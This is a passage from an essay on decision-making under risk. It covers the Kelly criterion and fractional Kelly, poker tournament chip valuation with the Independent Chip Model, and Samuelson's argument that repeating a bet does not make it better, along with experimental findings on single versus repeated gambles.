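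Kelly described a case where his rule does not apply. Suppose a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value, because he will get another dollar next week whether he wins or loses. The translator who sends cold emails is in nearly the same position. Her next free hour does not depend on whether the last email worked, so she can ignore Kelly and follow the poker player's rule with her time, but not with savings that took her ten years to build.

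He also conceded that if the game stopped after a fixed number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler weighed being broke against having a fortune. His argument relies on a long series of bets, and economists and philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, justifies the rule for a shorter one.

### When the odds are only an estimate

*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) names two main criticisms of Kelly's rule, its large short-term risk and its sensitivity to errors in the estimated odds. Thorp calculated that a player who always stakes the Kelly fraction has about a one in two chance of his bankroll falling to half its starting size at some point, and about a one in ten chance of it falling to a tenth. He cannot go broke if he can keep cutting his stakes, but many people would give up long before their bankroll fell to a tenth.

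The second criticism matters more outside casinos. Suppose a player thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of winning the ten-per-cent bet, but the true chance is 8 per cent. He still has an edge of 20 per cent, but the correct Kelly stake is 1.4 per cent of his bankroll, not the 3.6 per cent he calculated. If he stakes 3.6 per cent, his bankroll shrinks by about 0.1 per cent per bet. If he staked half as much, it would grow by about 0.13 per cent per bet. He could hardly detect his error of two percentage points in fewer than several hundred tries.

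Many professionals therefore stake only part of the Kelly fraction, a practice called fractional Kelly. Thorp found that half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the bankroll from one in two to one in eight. The chance of doubling the bankroll before halving it rises from two in three to eight in nine. In his experience, most people gladly accept slower growth for the lower risk.

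Betting too much does more harm than betting too little. If the player's true edge is half what he thinks, full Kelly gives him large swings and no growth, while half Kelly is the right bet size. If his estimate was correct, he gives up only a quarter of his growth by betting half Kelly. Thorp also thinks people are more likely to overestimate an edge than to underestimate it. A system that worked in old data may have worked by luck, and one that really works attracts imitators, who reduce the edge.

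Staking less can also be understood as trusting the estimate less. The ten-per-cent bet breaks even at a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. If a player estimates 10 per cent but moves halfway back towards 6.7 to allow for wishful thinking, he gets 8.3 per cent. The full Kelly stake at 8.3 per cent is 1.8 per cent of the bankroll, exactly half the full Kelly stake at 10 per cent. *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes a similar but more general result for investments.

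Bill Benter bet this way professionally at the Hong Kong racetracks. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how he built a computer model of each horse's chances and combined its estimates with the chances implied by the public's bets. He staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommended, because his estimates might be wrong, and he limited his bets further because large ones moved the odds against him.

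Thorp tested a sports-betting system with similar care in 1994. He put up $50,000, used deliberately low estimates of his edge, and bet on 101 days, usually five to fifteen times a day. He finished $123,000 ahead and was never more than a few thousand dollars behind. His model had predicted a profit of about $89,000, and he attributed part of the difference to luck. The careers of Thorp and Benter, like those of Duke and Hall, are success stories and so weak evidence, but the arithmetic of overbetting does not depend on them.

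Ziemba and MacLean describe a case closer to an ordinary large decision. The investor Mohnish Pabrai considered a company whose shares, by his estimate, had an 80 per cent chance of at least doubling in two years, a 19 per cent chance of breaking even and a 1 per cent chance of becoming worthless. The Kelly stake was 97.5 per cent of the investor's wealth, but Pabrai invested 10 per cent. Ziemba and MacLean think he was right to stay far below the formula, since he had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities. No one can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance of total loss from a 10 per cent chance by studying one company, and if the chance were 10 per cent, with a 71 per cent chance of doubling, the Kelly stake would fall to 75 per cent.

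### Sixty-one people and a favourable coin

These mistakes are common even when the odds are known. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young professionals at finance firms. Haghani and Dewey told them that the coin would come up heads 60 per cent of the time. They could stake any part of their money on either side at even odds and keep what they had at the end, up to a limit of $250, which they would learn only when they came close to it.

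The Kelly stake for this coin is 20 per cent of the bankroll on heads every time. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked the same share, between 10 and 20 per cent, reached the limit 95 per cent of the time. Only 21 per cent of the participants reached it, and 28 per cent went bust. The average payout was $91, while a player staking a steady share in that range could have expected nearly $240.

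The average stake was 15 per cent of the bankroll, which would have been close to ideal if the participants had kept to it, but they bet too little and then too much. Eighteen staked everything on a single flip. Some raised their bets after losses to win the money back, so their stakes were largest when they could least afford them. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and the 13 who did so most often were more likely to do it just after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Only five of the 61 had heard of Kelly's rule, and it did not seem to help two of those five. One barely doubled his money, and the other had only broken even after about 100 flips.

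Haghani and Dewey point out that Kelly's rule may not be the right standard here. The $25 was a gift and surely not all the participants owned, so they could sensibly have taken more risk than Kelly would. But staking everything at once was still a mistake. Someone who bet all $25 on the first flip had a 40 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing, and since nobody could win more than $250, his expected payout was at most 0.6 × 250 = $150. A steady player could expect almost $90 more than that. The participants had about 300 more flips to come, and anyone who went bust lost the chance to use their edge on them. Protecting the bankroll was therefore also the way to earn the most on average.

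Without the limit, this would no longer be true. A player who staked 20 per cent on each of 300 flips would have an expected final bankroll of $3.2 million and a typical one of about $10,500, and staking everything each time would raise the average further. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people should prefer the average or the typical result, but it suggests that most people have no settled method for choosing bet sizes, even after training in finance. The sample was small and far from random, and experienced poker players might have done better.

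### One life in a tournament

Poker also has bets that a player cannot repeat. A player who loses all his chips in a cash game can usually buy more, but in a standard tournament he is out, and the prizes depend on the order in which players go out. When he considers calling a bet for all his tournament chips, he cannot rely on later hands to even out the luck.

Players work out what their chips are worth with the Independent Chip Model, also called the Malmuth–Harville method. *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) traces it to a 1986 newspaper article by the poker writer Mason Malmuth and to earlier work on horse races by the statistician David Harville. The model sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to his share of the chips. For second place, it removes the winner's chips and gives each remaining player a chance equal to his share of what is left. It repeats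 this step for third place and below.

Suppose four players have equal stacks and the prizes for first, second and third are 50, 30 and 20. Each player is equally likely to finish in any place, so each has an expected prize of 25. One player now bets everything, and another has to decide whether to call. Ignoring the blinds, if he folds, he keeps his stack and his expected prize of 25. If he calls and loses, he gets nothing. If he calls and wins, he holds half the chips and the two remaining opponents hold a quarter each.

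His chance of finishing first is then 1/2. If one of the others wins instead, he holds two of the three remaining stacks, so he finishes second with probability 2/3. His overall chance of second place is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and his chance of third is the remaining 1/6. His expected prize is

1/2 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 + 1/6 × 20 = 38.3.

If a tournament player calls a bet for all his chips and wins, he doubles his chips, but his expected prize rises only from 25 to 38.3. To justify the call, he must win at least 25/38.3, or 65 per cent, of the time. In a cash game he would need to win 50 per cent of the time. A pair of tens beats an ace and a king about 55 per cent of the time, so a player who knew he had this matchup should call in the cash game and fold in the tournament.

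The chance of winning that a player needs to justify a bet depends on the prizes. Some tournaments give several equal prizes, often entry to a bigger event, and a player who has secured one gains nothing from extra chips.

| Prizes for first, second and third | Expected prize with one stack | Expected prize with two stacks | Chance of winning needed to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
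| 50, 30, 20 | 25 | 38.3 | 65% |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 25 | 33.3 | 75% |

The two players who stay out of the hand gain from it whoever wins. Once one opponent is out, each of them has an expected prize of (100 − 38.3)/2 = 30.8, up from 25. If the call is an even gamble, the players in the hand each lose 5.8 on average, and the others each gain 5.8. The mathematician George Gilbert proved a general version of this result in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009). Under the model, any fair bet in chips against a single opponent lowers a player's expected prize and raises the expected prizes of those who stay out, provided at least one remaining player will win less than the second prize.

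Tournament chips therefore follow the same kind of curve as Bernoulli's utility of money. The first stack is worth 25 and the second adds only 13.3. Bernoulli based his curve on an assumption about how much people enjoy extra wealth, but the tournament curve comes from the prize list. Even a player who cares only about his expected winnings should refuse many bets that would gain him chips on average, because the poker player's rule applies to money, not chips. People can make the mistake of counting chips instead of money with anything that stands in for what they want. A manager offered double her salary for a job she may lose within a year should ask how much the extra money would add to her life.

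The model's values are approximate because it does not account for the players' skill or who must post the next blinds. Diaconis and Ethier tested it on the last three players in the main event of the 2019 World Series of Poker, who were competing for prizes of $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. If they had agreed to split the money in proportion to their chips, the leader would have received $12.7 million, more than the first prize. The model gave him $8.39 million and the player with the fewest chips $5.33 million. A more exact calculation, which assumed that players won and lost chips in small, fair steps, gave the player with the fewest chips about $54,000 less than the model did.

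*Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) compared the model with real results, using 2,500 chip counts from tournaments with 33,478 players in total. The model predicted winnings much better than assuming that everyone would finish in the order of their current chip counts. When ten or fewer players remained, those in the top quarter by chips won more than the model predicted, by about 0.56 per cent of the prize money, and those in the bottom quarter won less, by about 0.44 per cent. This may be because better players had collected more chips by then. The discrepancy is too small to change the advice much. If the doubled stack in the example were worth 38.9 instead of 38.3, the caller would need a 64 per cent chance of winning instead of 65.

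A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out the pressure that players with large stacks can put on players with small ones. *ICM Out!* (2026) describes a chip leader who bets everything against a player with fewer chips. The leader will survive if he loses, but his opponent must risk elimination to call. An opponent who needs a 65 per cent chance of winning to call will fold most hands, so the leader can take chips from him without a showdown. People can take advantage of caution when they can see it, and a worker whose employer knows that she will never risk leaving may have the same problem when she asks for a raise.

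### Selling shares

Tournament players can also make a large bet smaller by selling shares of their entries. A player who sells half of his entry for half its price pays half the cost and keeps half of any prize.

Suppose a player with $10,000 enters $1,000 tournaments, and his results match those in Mitchell's model, with an average profit of $200 and a standard deviation of $6,250 per tournament. If he pays for every entry himself, he has 10 buy-ins. The model gives a 21.5 per cent risk of going broke with 100 buy-ins, which implies a risk of about 86 per cent with 10, because the chances of successive losses multiply. If he sells half of each entry, he has the equivalent of 20 buy-ins and his risk falls to about 74 per cent. If he sells nine tenths, he has the equivalent of 100 and his risk falls to 21.5 per cent. His stake in each tournament is then $100, or 1 per cent of his bankroll,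 which is still slightly more than the Kelly stake for a tournament with these payoffs.

Selling a share divides a risk, while playing more tournaments repeats it, and the two have opposite effects on the spread.

| What the player holds | Expected profit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One whole entry | $200 | $6,250 |
| Ten whole entries | $2,000 | about $19,800 |
| A tenth of each of ten entries | $200 | about $1,980 |

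Playing ten whole entries instead of one makes the player more likely to finish ahead, but it also triples the spread of his results in dollars. Taking a tenth share in each of ten entries gives the same expected profit as one whole entry, with less than a third of the spread. Bernoulli's merchant benefited in the same way when he split his goods between two ships. Samuelson denied that repetition could turn a bad bet into a good one, but he agreed that subdividing a risk makes it easier to bear.

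The player gives up profit to get this safety. If he sells nine tenths of his entry at face value, the buyers collect $180 of the $200 that he earns on average. A player with a good record can charge a premium. At 10 per cent, he receives $990 towards an entry that costs $1,000, so he risks only $10 for a tenth of the prizes, which is worth $120 on average. The buyers still expect to make $90 if he is as good as he says. Few buyers can check that, because it takes thousands of tournaments to measure a player's skill. A player with only $10 at stake also may not try as hard as one who has paid for himself.

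Two players of similar skill can swap a tenth share in each other's entries without having to agree on a price. Neither gives up any expected profit, and each now depends on two results instead of one. If the two results are independent and equally spread out, the swap lowers each player's standard deviation by only about 9 per cent, because each still carries nine tenths of their own result.

The restaurant owner can do something similar. If partners pay for four fifths of the business, she stakes a fifth of what she would have staked alone and can keep enough savings to try again. Her partners can hold shares in several restaurants, although a recession may hurt all the restaurants at once. Other large choices, such as marrying or moving abroad for a job, are harder to divide. But before a person accepts a job abroad, she can ask her employer to pay her moving costs and keep her old job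 open for a year, so that the employer takes on part of what she could lose.

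## The case that repetition does not improve a bet

A poker player can make a bet smaller by selling shares in his entry. Someone who finds a bet too risky to take once might instead think of taking it many times so that the luck averages out. Samuelson argued in 1963 that this is a mistake, although the poker player's rule seems to recommend it.

Samuelson had offered some colleagues a bet over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One distinguished scholar refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. Samuelson assumed that the scholar would have to play all hundred. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, notes that American prices have risen about tenfold since, so the bet was like one to win $2,000 or lose $1,000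 today.

A hundred of these bets look very good, with an expected gain of 100 × $50 = $5,000. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 or fewer, and the probability of that is about 1 in 2,300. The philosopher Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as calling the offer "so attractive that no sane person would reject it".

Samuelson accepted the arithmetic but thought his colleague was wrong to focus on the chance of a loss. That chance had shrunk, but the largest possible loss had grown from $100 to $10,000. Someone who always picks the option more likely to leave him better off will make some terrible choices, such as accepting a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars against a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. His preferences can also be circular. Suppose bet X wins $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses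 $100, while bet Z loses $1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise wins $100. By his rule he prefers X to no bet and no bet to Z, yet he also prefers Z to X, because Z pays more than X 74 per cent of the time.

### Working back from the last bet

The colleague told Samuelson that he believed in maximising expected utility. Samuelson proved that anyone who does this and would always refuse the single bet must also refuse the hundred.

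The proof is easiest to follow from the end. Suppose the colleague has played 99 bets and has one left. He has lost at most $9,900 or won at most $19,800, and wherever he stands in that range, he would rather not play again. Adding the last bet therefore lowers his expected utility whatever happened in the first 99, so he should prefer 99 bets to 100. But now the 99th bet is the last one, and the same reasoning applies to it. He should prefer 98 bets to 99, 97 to 98, and so on down to no bets at all. If w is his starting wealth, u his utility, Sₙ his total winnings after n bets and E the expected value, then

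E[u(w + S₁₀₀)] < E[u(w + S₉₉)] < … < E[u(w + S₁)] < u(w).

The condition is that he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the first 99 bets could bring him to, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. If he would accept it anywhere in that range, the argument may fail. Samuelson seems to have thought the condition harmless for a well-paid professor.

Samuelson's own sketch of the proof began with the first bet. The philosopher Lara Buchak objected that a person who expects a long series of bets might accept the first for the sake of the later ones. Starting the proof from the last bet avoids her objection, because no later bets follow it.

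Stefánsson points to a different weakness. The proof assumes that if a person would decline an extra bet after every possible result of the earlier ones, he should also decline it before he knows the result. Cautious people often violate this assumption, though it sounds obvious. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34, and each pays nothing on its other tickets. If a cautious person learned that the drawn ticket was among the first 34, he might well choose B, which would then be a certain $2,400. If he learned that it was among the other 66, he would not care, since both options pay nothing. By the assumption, he should therefore choose B before the draw as well. Yet he may prefer A then, because he will probably get nothing either way, and a 33 per cent chance of $3,500 looks better than a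 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that this person makes plans he will not keep, because after choosing A he would want to switch to B on hearing that the ticket was among the first 34. Stefánsson thinks the person's preferences can still be reasonable, since A turns out better than B on 33 of the tickets, and the preferences are consistent with theories such as Buchak's, in which people can weigh risk separately from utility. The proof therefore applies to people who already accept expected utility, but it cannot by itself persuade someone who thinks caution about a single bet is reasonable in its own right. However, Stefánsson acknowledges that a person who gives up the assumption may have to refuse a bet when he looks at it alone and accept the same bet when he looks at it as one of a lifetime's bets, and that he then needs a reason for choosing one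 view over the other.

The theorem also applies to ordinary purchases. Stefánsson gives the example of a two-year laptop warranty that on average costs the buyer more than it pays back. He suspects that most people would refuse the warranty if they were buying a hundred laptops for a firm, because the money saved would almost certainly cover the repairs. If they maximise expected utility, they must then be willing to refuse a single warranty at some level of wealth within the range that the hundred laptops could produce. The price of one laptop matters little to most people who can afford one, so they should probably refuse the warranty now.

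### Adding bets and subdividing them

Samuelson thought his colleague had a good idea but should have asked for a hundred bets, each to win $2 or lose $1.

| Offer | Expected gain | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 50% |
| A hundred bets, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 0.04% |
| A hundred bets, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 | 0.04% |

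A hundred large bets add risks together, while a hundred small bets divide the risk of the original bet, as a tournament player does by taking a tenth share in each of ten entries. Anyone who dislikes spread in outcomes should therefore prefer the hundred small bets to the single large one.

Samuelson used insurance to make the same point. An insurer that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles the most it could lose, though people often assume that insuring more ships makes it safer. If the number of owners doubles too, each owner is safer, because the most he could lose stays the same while a loss becomes less likely. The owners can also become safer without insuring more ships, if each sells half of his shares to someone new.

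Anyone who maximises expected utility and has a smooth utility curve will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough. The theorem then works in reverse, so a person who would accept each small bet at every level of wealth she might reach should also accept the whole series.

The advice to make many small bets is sound more because the bets are small than because there are many of them. The translator's email to a publisher is worth sending even if she sends only one, because she risks only fifteen minutes. Sending two hundred makes a contract likely. But if each email cost her a month's wages, and she would refuse to send one at any level of wealth she might reach, sending two hundred would be no better.

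It also matters who gives the advice, because the same start-up can be a good bet for an investor and a bad one for its founder, even if they agree about its chances. An investor who divides a fund among a hundred start-ups risks only a small part of it on each, so he can back companies that will probably fail. A founder who spends five years on one of those start-ups stakes a large part of her working life on it. If it fails and she starts another, she adds a second large risk to the first.

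### How sharply the curve would have to bend

The theorem depends on the colleague refusing the single bet at every level of wealth, which is a very strange preference. Suppose he refuses because each extra dollar is worth less to him than the one before, as Bernoulli proposed. His refusal means that gaining $200 would add less utility than losing $100 would take away. It follows that 200 times the value of the highest dollar in the bet must be less than 100 times the value of the lowest. These two dollars are $300 apart, so if he refuses at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar must fall by at least half with every $300 he gains.

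Because the value he places on an extra dollar halves this often, the first $300 he might win is worth at most $300 to him, measured in dollars at their current value to him. The next $300 is worth at most $150, the next at most $75, and so on, so no win is worth more than $600 to him. Losing $300 costs him at least $300, and losing the next $150 costs at least twice its face value, so a loss of $450 costs at least $600. He must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $450 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

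The economist Matthew Rabin proved a general result of this kind in 2000. In his best-known example, if a person who maximises expected utility refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Similarly, if she always refuses an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,050, she must refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone would refuse the larger bets whatever the prize, yet many people refuse the smaller ones.

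The utility function u = −exp(−0.005 × wealth) meets Samuelson's condition. Under it, each additional $139 of wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. Someone with this utility refuses the single bet at any level of wealth, and so refuses the hundred. About half of the expected harm that puts him off comes from series in which he loses $4,600 or more, which happen about once in thirty billion tries.

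Rich people refuse small favourable bets too. According to *Anomalies in expected utility theory*, in 2006 Nicholas Barberis and colleagues offered clients of a bank's private wealth division an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. The clients' median wealth was above $10 million, and 71 per cent refused. On Bernoulli's curve, anyone with more than $5,500 should accept, so the utility of wealth cannot explain these refusals.

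Whelan reached the same conclusion about Samuelson's colleague. He used a family of utility curves in which a single number measures risk aversion. That number is 1 for Bernoulli's curve, and studies of real behaviour often find values close to it. A person with $10,001 would need a value above 8.5 to refuse the hundred bets and above 48 to refuse the single one. Someone with a value between 8.5 and 48 would take one bet and refuse a hundred, the opposite of what the colleague wanted. Whelan thinks the colleague's real departure from expected utility was refusing the single bet, not accepting the hundred. The value of money to a professor with a comfortable salary could hardly justify that refusal.

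### People who grow bolder as they grow richer

In the article's last footnote, Samuelson warned against reading too much into his theorem. Someone who refuses the bet now might accept it if he were richer. If losing money also did him only limited harm, he might reasonably accept a long enough series. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross went further and concluded that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

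Whelan argues that the footnote does not exempt most people, even though most people take larger risks when they have more money. Ross's result requires that the utility of winning can grow without limit and that there is a limit to how much a loss can hurt, and it allows people to lose more than they own. Whelan excluded bets with such losses and studied people who take larger risks as they become richer. He found that many of them need more wealth to accept several bets than to accept one.

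By Bernoulli's formula, a person with wealth w should accept the single bet if (w + 200) × (w − 100) is greater than w², which is true when w is above $200. If he must play twice, he can end up $400 ahead, $100 ahead or $200 behind, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about $248. A man with $220 should therefore take one bet and refuse two. Winning the first bet would make him more willing to take the second, but losing it would leave him with $120, and he would then have to play a second bet that could leave him with $20.

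| Offer on Bernoulli's curve | Wealth needed to accept |
|---|---|
| One bet | $200 |
| Two bets, with no right to stop | about $248 |
| Two bets, with the right to stop after the first | about $181 |

The last row is a simple case of a result that Whelan credits to the economist Christian Gollier (1996). If a person may stop whenever he likes, he can reasonably accept a first bet that he would refuse on its own. A man with $190 should take the first of two bets, play again if he wins, and stop if he loses. The first bet is worth more to him because he can continue after a win and stop after a loss before he loses more.

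Job applicants and people who send cold emails can nearly always stop, so Gollier's case fits them better than Samuelson's. For them, the prospect of further tries can improve the first one. But the improvement comes from being able to quit. Samuelson's colleague argued for playing every bet so that the luck would average out, and a person who does that gives up the right to stop.

Whelan proved his result only for bets that are small relative to a person's wealth. He checked larger bets numerically, using one family of smooth curves, and notes that curves with a kink can behave differently. For example, if the colleague weighs each dollar below his present wealth 2.5 times as heavily as each dollar above it, one bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500 = +25, so he accepts them.

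He does not violate Samuelson's theorem, because he does not meet its condition. He refuses the single bet only when his wealth is within about $33 of the kink, so he would accept it after winning $200 or losing $100. Samuelson anticipated a kink of this kind and remarked that giving the man a dollar before offering the bet would get rid of it. A dollar would be enough for a bet of $2 against $1.

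However, the kink has to stay at the colleague's starting wealth. If he gets used to each result and measures the next bet from his new wealth, he will value every bet at −25 and refuse them one at a time. So whether he accepts the series depends on whether he thinks about the total or about each toss.

### One play or many in experiments

Many people do share the colleague's preferences. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, put his choice to 506 Americans in an online survey. They found that 25 per cent would take the single bet and 49 per cent would take the hundred. Their reported test statistics imply that 141 people, or 28 per cent, made the same pair of choices as the colleague. But a larger group of 236 refused both, while 106 accepted both and 23 took only the single bet. The questions were hypothetical, and some people may have paid little attention,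 but about half refused the hundred bets, an offer that Kahneman thought no sane person would refuse.

The survey also included a business version of the problem, based on an exercise that the economist Richard Thaler ran with the chief executive and 25 division heads of one company. Each division head considered a project with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three would have accepted it, but the chief executive wanted all 25 projects to go ahead. Together, the projects have an expected gain of $12.5 million and about a 5 per cent chance of an overall loss. In the survey, 30 per cent accepted one project and 47 per cent accepted the set of 25. The chief executive's preference makes sense if the company can easily afford to lose $1 million, because each project is then a good bet on its own. But a division head who may lose his job if his one project fails faces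 a different bet from the company's.

People can also stop seeing a bet as part of a series. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, found that some people reject a single gamble but accept a repeated one, with acceptance rising from 43 to 63 per cent. But when the researchers singled out one gamble from a larger set, people tended to judge it alone again. Physicians likewise made different choices when they considered patients one at a time than when they thought about the general pattern. A person deciding whether to accept a particular job will probably judge it alone too, even if she has promised herself that she will treat her career as a series of bets.

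Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, tested what people believe about repeated gambles. Business graduate students considered playing simple gambles, including Samuelson's, once, 5 times or 50 times. For each, they named the sure amount they considered equally good and estimated the spread of results. They understood that the standard deviation of the total grows with the number of plays, but they still showed evidence of the mistake Samuelson had described. Their sense of risk had little to do with the standard deviation and more to do with how likely they thought a loss was.

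They also overestimated that likelihood. The real chance of an overall loss in fifty of Samuelson's bets is under 1 per cent. They were also wrong about how repetition affects the chance that the total will land near its expected value, according to *The neural correlates of risky decision making across short and long runs* (Rao, Dunn and colleagues, 2015). That chance falls as bets are added. A hundred of Samuelson's bets have only about a one in four chance of finishing within $500 of the expected $5,000.

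Because people misjudge the total, showing it to them can change their choices. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, found that many people who refused to play a gamble several times accepted once they saw the probability of each possible total. Even when the totals had the same distribution, people reacted to how much they could lose on a single play. Benartzi and Thaler call this myopic loss aversion, and one would expect it from someone who measures each toss from a new starting point. They also found that workers put more of their retirement savings into shares after seeing long-term instead of one-year rates of return. So people choose differently when they see the whole series, which most would probably want to see before deciding. This does not settle whether the bolder choice is better, since a worker close to retirement may have good reason to fear a loss that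 a younger one could make up.

If a long series were enough to make people think clearly, repetition should also remove other well-known departures from expected utility. DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, with seven studies and 2,391 people. One question offered a sure $60 or an 80 per cent chance of $100. Another divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25 per cent chance of $60 or a 20 per cent chance of $100. This does not change which option has the higher expected utility, so a person who takes the sure $60 should also prefer the 25 per cent chance of $60. Most people who take the sure $60 instead choose the 20 per cent chance of $100 in the second question.

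DeKay and colleagues told some participants that their choice would apply to a single gamble and others that it would apply to ten or a hundred. Earlier, smaller experiments had found that the inconsistency disappeared with repetition, but in the new ones it only shrank. In the six studies where the same people answered both questions, 56 per cent of those playing once switched in this way, compared with 48 per cent of those playing many times. On a similar pair of questions with much smaller probabilities, the figure fell from 61 to 47 per cent. When DeKay and colleagues combined their results with the earlier ones, the effects in repeated play were 50 to 60 per cent as large as in single play.

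One group of 45 students chose between a certain total of 600 cents and a hundred gambles. They were told that the gambles would pay about 800 cents in total, with a 90 per cent chance of between 730 and 860, and they knew that they might receive the money. The chance that the gambles would pay more than 600 cents was above 99.999 per cent, yet 26 of the students took the 600 cents. The difference was only about two dollars, so they had little reason to think hard. DeKay and colleagues suspect that many participants ignored the number of plays because it was the same for both options, and so chose as they would have for a single gamble.

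## The case that a single large choice may be treated more cautiously

Samuelson proved that a person who maximises expected utility should not accept a hundred bets if he would refuse each one on its own. He assumed that a person should go by an average even when he chooses only once. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had asked 85 years earlier why anyone should do that.

### Peirce's two packs of cards

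Peirce, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878), imagined a man who must draw one card from either of two packs. One has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Peirce thought the man should clearly draw from the mostly red pack, but he found it hard to say why.

Peirce understood probability as a frequency. A 25/26 chance of red means that about 25 in every 26 draws will be red in a long series. But this man draws once, and his card will be either red or black. If he chooses the red pack and draws the black card, he can say that he acted reasonably, though this will not comfort him. Peirce was right that a few more draws would not solve the problem, because a person takes only a finite number of risks in a lifetime and can never be certain of the average result. His further claim that every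 gambler who plays long enough must go broke is wrong, because a player with an edge and a large enough bankroll probably never will.

His solution was that "logicality inexorably requires that our interests shall *not* be limited". A man who cares about everyone who will ever face such a choice has a reason to prefer the red pack, because most of those who choose it will do well. A man who is not so unselfish himself can still recognise that such unselfishness is possible and choose as an unselfish man would.

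Few people would accept this as the whole explanation. The last person alive, with no community left to care about, would still be foolish to draw from the black pack. Later writers mostly avoid the problem by giving up the idea that probability is only a frequency. Wilkinson, for example, allows probabilities to be degrees of belief or measures of the evidence, and either can apply to a single card. Peirce still rejected this approach in 1903, when he dismissed as worthless, in *Lowell Lecture VI*, what other writers had said about using the calculus of probabilities to judge individual cases.

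Peirce's example also doesn't show that people should maximise expected utility in a single choice. Everyone prefers the red pack because it gives a better chance of the same prize, so the choice requires no averaging. Suppose the man could instead have a pleasant but imperfect eternity for certain. If misery counts as 0 and happiness as 1, a man who maximises expected utility should take the certain option only if it is worth more than 25/26, or about 0.96. A more cautious man might take it at 0.92. The dispute about single large choices is over whether the cautious man is making a mistake.

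### Lopes and the short run

The psychologist Lola Lopes argued in 1981 that people should not apply long-run averages to short-run choices. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, describe her best-known example, which uses the St Petersburg game. In the usual version, someone tosses a coin until it comes up heads. The player wins $2 if the first head comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, and the number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Judged by expected value, no one should sell this game for $100. But when Lopes simulated a hundred businesses that each sold a million games at that price, 90 were still in profit at the end.

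The example is a weaker objection to expected value than it appears, because no business can pay unlimited sums. If the seller can pay at most a billion dollars, the game has an expected value of about $31, so selling it for $100 is also a good bet on average. Lopes's account of what people want from a single choice is more convincing. *When time is of the essence* (Lopes, 1996) suggests that people try to raise the chance that the option they choose will leave them better off than the one they pass up. She defends such rules for people with an aspiration level, meaning a result they need or hope to reach. *Between Hope and Fear* (Lopes, 1986) describes this level as depending on immediate needs and opportunities, and distinguishes it from a person's lasting preference for security or large gains.

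Someone who owes 15 units tomorrow and has exactly 15 should refuse the ten-per-cent bet, however good it is on average, but someone who owes 15 and has only 1 should take it, even if the chance of winning were 5 per cent and the expected value negative. *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays* (Wulff, Hills and Hertwig, 2012) cites a similar case from research on foraging, in which a bird that must eat regularly to avoid starving should not hold out for a better long-run average that may come too late.

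Samuelson had already shown that always picking the option more likely to come out ahead can lead to circular preferences. Ranking options by their chance of reaching a fixed target avoids this, because each option gets a single number and numbers cannot rank in a circle. But a person who looks only at that chance will treat missing the target by a dollar and missing it by everything they own as equally bad. Lopes therefore suggested that people use both a weighted average and the chance of reaching the target. Her account does not include an agreed way to combine them.

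The psychologists Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel replied to Lopes's proposal in *Risk* (1983). They rejected her objections to expected utility and suggested that preferences like those of Samuelson's colleague can reverse when people shift the point from which they measure gains and losses. In a later paper, Tversky and Kahneman stated the central defence of expected utility, which is that its derivation does not refer to the long run. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from principles about single choices. One is that preferences should not run in a circle. Another, usually called independence, is that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B, if the other 70 per cent brings the same result either way. Anyone who follows all the principles will choose as if maximising expected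 utility on some scale, even if she chooses only once.

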